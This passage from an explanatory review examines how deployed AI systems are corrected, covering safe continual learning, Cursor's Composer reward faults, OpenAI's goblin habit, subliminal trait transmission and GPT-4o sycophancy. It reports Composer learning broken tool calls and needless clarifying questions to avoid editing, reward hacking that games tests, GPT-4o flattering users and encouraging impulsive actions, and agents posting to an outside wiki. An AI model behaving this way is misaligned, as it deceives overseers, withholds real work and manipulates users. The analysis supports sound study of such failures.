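| CPPO-PID | 577 | 24% | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 18% | 14% | 25,014 |

No method combined safety, memory and good performance in all three simulations. Safe EWC came closest on the runner, with the lowest safety cost and less forgetting than PPO, but it earned about a fifth less reward. On the arm, it kept the safety cost low but completed only 14 percent of tasks. A fallen mug counts as a 90-degree tilt, so Safe EWC subtracts 450 from the reward on every step after the mug falls, which may have taught the arm to avoid the task.

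Costs on the arm varied so much between runs that the ranking there is uncertain; PPO's standard deviation was more than twice its average. The totals also don't show whether each method stayed within a set limit.

A learner can have a low total cost because it does very little. A version of PPO that replayed old experience had a total cost of only 667 on the runner because it barely ran and so rarely broke the speed limit, but it earned a quarter of PPO's reward. Testers therefore need to measure useful work as well as violations after a correction.

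Coursey and colleagues also tried to make unsafe habits easier to forget by giving less protection to the weights associated with them. On the runner, this reduced the total safety cost only from 6,423 with ordinary EWC to 6,294, because the reward still favored speeding.

### Real machines and the decision to stop

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) let robots retrain themselves while operating. A learned model predicts the robot's observations and rewards 15 steps ahead. If the prediction errors differ from their running average by more than three standard deviations, the robot starts training again, using only data recorded after the change.

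The researchers tested this on a physical one-tenth-scale car that had trained for 10 million steps in simulation. On the real track, it drove jerkily, came too close to the walls and crashed. Its driving became stable after about eight minutes of further training. When they later put socks on the rear wheels to reduce grip, the car sometimes spun out in corners before it learned to drive more slowly.

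Crashes are tolerable with a model car. Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that a reinforcement learning agent has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, and they call unconstrained exploration "most often a dealbreaker" in the real world. They suggest adding safe reinforcement learning methods or a supervising controller that could prevent mistakes.

The program ends training when several signals have leveled off, including reward, prediction errors and a measure of how much training still improves the policy. No single signal is enough. The policy trains inside the learned model, so it can seem finished only because the model doesn't yet include the harder situations. A simulated four-legged robot with a weakened hind leg usually walked steadily again after about four minutes, but in one run the signals never leveled off and the program aborted the run.

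How long a robot should keep adapting depends on its situation. Domberg and Schildbach give the example of an inspection robot with a damaged joint, which might need to adapt only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic. A rover on another planet has no mechanic, so it may have to keep trying despite the risk of further damage.

The model car kept training for about 25 minutes after its driving had become stable, until its reward was close to the simulation level. During that time it mainly learned to drive faster and take corners more tightly. Stopping earlier would have left the car slower but avoided much of this experimentation. After a correction, the old reward level would be a poor target because the new objective scores the same behavior differently. Designers would need a separate standard for when to stop, such as maximum rates for the old fault and for safety violations.

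### When designers choose the moment of change

Most of these tests change the environment but not the objective, which limits what they show about corrections. Domberg and Schildbach leave reward changes to future work. The forecasting method in Tomashevskiy's adjustment-speed study might not react to a correction, because it describes conditions using only situations and actions. If the designers changed the reward and the traffic stayed the same, the forecast change would be close to zero and the shield wouldn't tighten.

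In another respect, a correction is easier for a shield to handle than a change in traffic. A change in traffic may make the shield's risk predictions outdated, but a new reward doesn't alter how likely a maneuver is to end in a collision. A shield that was accurate before the correction should therefore remain accurate, unless the learner begins to visit untested situations.

The larger difference is that designers decide when a correction takes effect, whereas traffic can change before a car has finished learning. Designers also know the correction's size in advance, so they could divide it into steps that the learner can adapt to safely. This would keep rewarding some of the old behavior for longer, as blending the old objective into the new one does.

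They can also take the system out of service. This immediately stops the old harm, along with everything useful the system was doing. A car in traffic can't just switch off, so it needs a simple fallback that brings it to a safe stop.

Retraining offline lets the learner make its mistakes in simulation or train on stored records. Vernade and colleagues note that stored data can replace the random actions many learners begin with. But offline training moves some of the risk from the learning period to release. The model car trained for 10 million simulated steps and still crashed when it began driving in the real world.

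A staged release limits that risk by giving the new version only a small share of the work at first. Suppose a product handles 100,000 tasks a day, the old fault affects 1 percent of them, and the designers want evidence that the new version causes a serious failure less than once in 1,000 tasks. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 tasks would have only a 5 percent chance of showing no failures. If the new version gets 1 percent of the work, it needs three days to complete 3,000 tasks. During those days, the old version handles the other 297,000 tasks and repeats the old fault in about 2,970 of them.

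Giving the new version 10 percent of the work would provide the same evidence in about seven hours, with only 270 more old faults. But if serious failures take a day to discover, a version that fails once in 1,000 tasks would cause about ten such failures in that time, compared with one in the smaller trial. The new version also has to stay fixed during either trial, because if it keeps learning, the earlier tasks will have tested a model that is no longer in use.

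## Reports from deployed systems

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor updates Composer and gave two examples of faults in Composer's reward that Cursor found and corrected. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. A three-day trial of a single version would not fit this process, because about 14 more versions could come out before the trial ended.

### Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions

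Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and runs several tests on the new version, including CursorBench. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version.

Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained, so experience from before a correction doesn't build up as it does in a large replay buffer. Jackson and colleagues add that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

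Cursor discarded cases with broken tool calls, so they effectively received a reward of 0. If a successful attempt receives 1 and a failed one −1, an attempt with probability p of success receives 2p − 1 on average, which is −0.6 when p is 0.2. A broken call therefore receives more reward than a genuine attempt does on average whenever p is below one half.

Composer could learn to make broken tool calls even though those cases were discarded from training. Each penalty for a failed attempt makes similar attempts less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, other outputs become more likely, including broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, the same as a failed attempt, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of success.

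The other fault was that Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward asking remained the safer choice however rarely Composer edited. Jackson and colleagues say that editing rates would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened.

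Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues chart the edit percentage over time, but their explanation gives no figures for the decline, no formula for the new reward and no recovery time. They also don't report whether pre-release tests had detected either habit.

This correction is harder to check than the one for broken calls, because broken calls should become rare, but Composer should still ask some questions. A normal editing rate doesn't prove that it asks them at the right times. It could edit too hastily when a request is ambiguous and ask needless questions when the request is clear.

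Jackson and colleagues do report results for the training method as a whole. They ran A/B tests with Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. The share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. These figures don't measure what happened after either repair.

In May 2026, Cursor reported unexpected reward hacking by a later version, Composer 2.5, which had trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, Cursor removes a feature from a program, asks the model to rebuild it and uses the program's tests as the reward. The new hacks came from different training tasks than the earlier ones, so they weren't a relapse, but they suggest that a product like Composer will need repeated corrections.

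Cursor had earlier used the same approach on Tab, which, somewhat like a recommender system, suggests code that the user accepts or ignores. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jai report that the retrained Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. The comparison covers only the old and new default models, so it doesn't show how Tab behaved in between, although Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step.

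### The goblins in ChatGPT

Composer's next version can include a correction within hours, but at OpenAI a correction came too late for a model already in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how several generations of the models behind ChatGPT increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The totals didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI didn't find the cause.

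The habit grew with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. This time, OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which added an instruction to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, which made the mentions about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

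OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. But as mentions of goblins became more common with the instruction, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it, from a much lower level.

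Such spreading doesn't always happen. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the habit in two small models by training them on answers that always included the word "goblin." They trained both models on this and three other behaviors, each under 15 different instructions, which gave 120 trained models. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under some other instructions appeared mostly under those instructions.

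Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how close each instruction brings the model to its default personality. Before training, they measured the distance between the model's internal activity under each instruction and its activity under the default prompt. Habits stayed more contained when the distance was larger, with correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. If this carries over to ChatGPT, the Nerdy personality may have been too similar to the default one to contain the goblin habit. But OpenAI used reinforcement learning on far larger models and did not publish a comparable measurement.

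Earlier training also affects how closely a habit is tied to one instruction. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues first taught the goblin habit under the default prompt and then under another instruction. The difference in the habit's frequency between that instruction and others fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Part of this drop is expected because the first round had already taught the model to mention goblins by default. But ChatGPT's history may have been similar if its general training data already contained creature words when the Nerdy reward reinforced them again.

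Goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Even with the same weights, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds if all Nerdy users had switched to personalities that mentioned goblins at the average rate for everyone else. The drop therefore measures how many users stopped using the Nerdy instruction, and the habit could have persisted in the weights.

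For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered out examples with creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

OpenAI couldn't apply the new filter to training it had already finished, so it added an instruction to Codex's prompt telling GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant." Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* recounts that users discovered it after GPT-5.5 came out, the week before OpenAI's April 29 explanation.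 OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for people who want the goblin references back.

### How an old reward reaches a new model

GPT-5.5 could have learned to overuse creature words without receiving the Nerdy reward itself. Developers often fine-tune a new model to imitate answers from existing ones, so if the old reward made creature words common in those answers, the new model would learn to use them too. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin," along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

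OpenAI describes this as a feedback loop: a reward makes a habit more common, the habit enters the training data, and the next model becomes more likely to produce it. Suppose the reward adds one creature mention per 1,000 answers in each generation of models, and reused data pass on half of the previous generation's rate. The rate rises from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 per 1,000 and approaches 2. If the designers then remove only the reward, the rate is still about 1 in the next generation and about 0.5 in the one after that. They also have to clean the data to keep the habit from passing to the next generation.

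Such loops seem more likely to fade than to grow without a continuing reward. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that a trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials in which models were repeatedly trained on documents written by their predecessors. Some of the clearest cases occurred with 30 documents per round, and the growth disappeared with 50. These results are consistent with the goblin habit needing the reward to keep spreading, but the experiments tested other traits in much smaller models.

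Keyword filtering is easier for a habit of mentioning goblins than for most faults, since a habit such as flattery has no short list of words to search for. But even with creature words, filtering can remove good examples. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so deleting every example that contained the word would have removed them too.

A trait can pass from one model to another through data that contain no visible sign of it, which researchers call *subliminal learning*. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how long such a trait lasts. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer owls and had each continue sequences of numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained words. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers, used its answers to train another fresh copy, and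 continued for ten generations.

When asked to choose an animal, the owl-trained models named the owl every time. The first generation trained on numbers named it in 55.6 percent of answers, and the tenth in 21.1 percent. The original model never named it in 300 answers.

The trait could also be present but hidden. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before every conversation, the tenth generation never named an owl in 180 answers. But the models' internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with the owl training. Adding one of these shifts to the original model, again without a system prompt, made it name owls in 18.9 percent of answers on average. As with conditional misalignment, a tester would have to recreate the old context to see the behavior.

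These chains show what is possible, but they aren't typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because an unusually large share of those models' answers passed the filter. Every generation also started from the same original model, which makes this kind of transmission easier. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on training only a small set of added weights, as Vo and colleagues did. They note that the effect disappeared in that study when training changed all the weights. Researchers have also found the effect in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works. Explaining the goblins doesn't require hidden transmission, since the words were plainly present in the data.

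### The sycophantic GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's objective, which caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a different use of the model's memory of users, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

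A small change in how reward signals are weighted can make training favor flattery, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If ratings have 30 percent of the total weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 7.1 to 6.9. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. The two answers tie when ratings have one third of the weight.

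None of OpenAI's tests before release measured sycophancy. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. User approval was a poor check because the new reward also trained the model to win approval.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it was trying to avoid new problems. The Decoder (2025) reported that the rollback reached free users first and paying users later on April 29. For a time, therefore, some users had the new version while others had the old one.

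In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later statement, OpenAI also announced changes to its release process. It was adding tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behavioral problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some updates early.

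Restoring the version of ChatGPT from before the April update removed whatever the update had added, but that older version may already have been sycophantic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March, before the update, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people describing incredible conversations with a chatbot that seemed to understand them as nobody else did.

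### Four ways to repair a deployed model

Over time, OpenAI used an instruction, a rollback and a retrained successor to correct sycophancy. Cursor corrected Composer's reward and continued training the same product. The companies published a measured effect on the old behavior for only one of these corrections.

| Repair | Example | Speed | Published effect on the old behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
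| Prompt instruction | GPT-4o, April 27, 2025 | The day the problem became clear | No figures |
| Rollback | GPT-4o, April 28–29, 2025 | About 24 hours | No figures |
| Corrected reward | Composer | Next release, possibly within five hours | No recovery figures |
| Retrained successor | GPT-5, August 2025 | More than three months | Sycophancy 69 to 75 percent less common |

Adding an instruction is the fastest way to correct a model because it doesn't change the weights, but for the same reason it leaves the learned behavior in place. OpenAI notes in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does. Zhao and colleagues compared the two in a small model they had trained to accept harmful requests. It accepted all of them without a system prompt and still accepted 26.2 percent with a prompt instructing it to refuse. The original model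 accepted none in either case.

A rollback restores the earlier weights, so users get the earlier behavior without waiting for the model to relearn it, but they also lose everything useful in the update. Rolling back worked for GPT-4o because OpenAI noticed the problem within days and had a recent version it considered acceptable. To undo the goblin habit, OpenAI would have had to go back at least to the model before GPT-5.1, and it suspects the habit may have started even earlier. Composer has many saved versions, but when a habit grows a little with each release, it is hard to tell which version to restore.

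Correcting the reward addresses the cause and preserves the product's other improvements, but it is the only one of the four repairs that makes users wait while the learner unlearns the behavior.

Retraining a successor gives developers time to change the reward, clean the data and test the result before release. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent for paying users.

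These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of the new reward, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. OpenAI also doesn't explain how independent the test scores were from the score used in training. If both missed the same kinds of flattery, GPT-5 could have learned them undetected. The comparison also shows that the rollback hadn't ended the problem, since the latest GPT-4o was still much more sycophantic than GPT-5.

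A successor can also inherit the fault, as GPT-5.5 did, so the four repairs work best together. An instruction or rollback can limit the harm while developers correct the reward and clean the data. Developers can then test the successor without the instruction, which might otherwise hide a habit still in the weights.

### What companies choose to publish

Laboratory experiments can't show which faults will appear in products with millions of users. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, points out that some failures arise only in the full range of real use. The goblins and the sycophancy support this point, since OpenAI's standard tests hadn't revealed either. Sheahan's remedy is to have reasoning models look for signs of such failures in users' responses.

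But the companies decide which faults outsiders learn about. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers had just published a report on about 17,000 posts they had found on a little-used German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

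Later that month, OpenAI released a framework for reporting misbehavior, along with six new cases. Pearl (2026), in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*, notes that OpenAI now intends to publish such cases faster, whether or not it has explained or fixed them. This could be especially useful for studying corrections, because a report published before the repair would let outsiders follow what happens next.

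Companies also choose which causes to discuss. In its two statements on sycophancy, OpenAI describes the problem as a mistake in weighing feedback. According to The Decoder's summary, a New York Times investigation found that OpenAI had optimized ChatGPT to increase usage. If so, OpenAI's account of what was wrong with the objective is incomplete, and a fix based on it might leave part of the incentive in place.

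Published cases probably overrepresent faults that are easy to notice. Users are more likely to notice an out-of-place mention of goblins in a coding session than a slight bias in medical or financial advice. Companies also have little reason to write about corrections that went smoothly. We therefore can't learn from these reports how often corrections cause trouble, or how long the trouble usually lasts.

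The A/B tests have control groups, but they compare whole versions of a product. To isolate the effect of a correction to Composer, Cursor could retrain a second copy with the old reward on the same data and randomly assign users to the two copies. For each release, it could then publish how often each copy issued broken tool calls on difficult tasks and how well it did everything else. Such a trial would be hard to justify for a model that encourages impulsive actions, so developers would have to compare the copies on recorded or simulated conversations.
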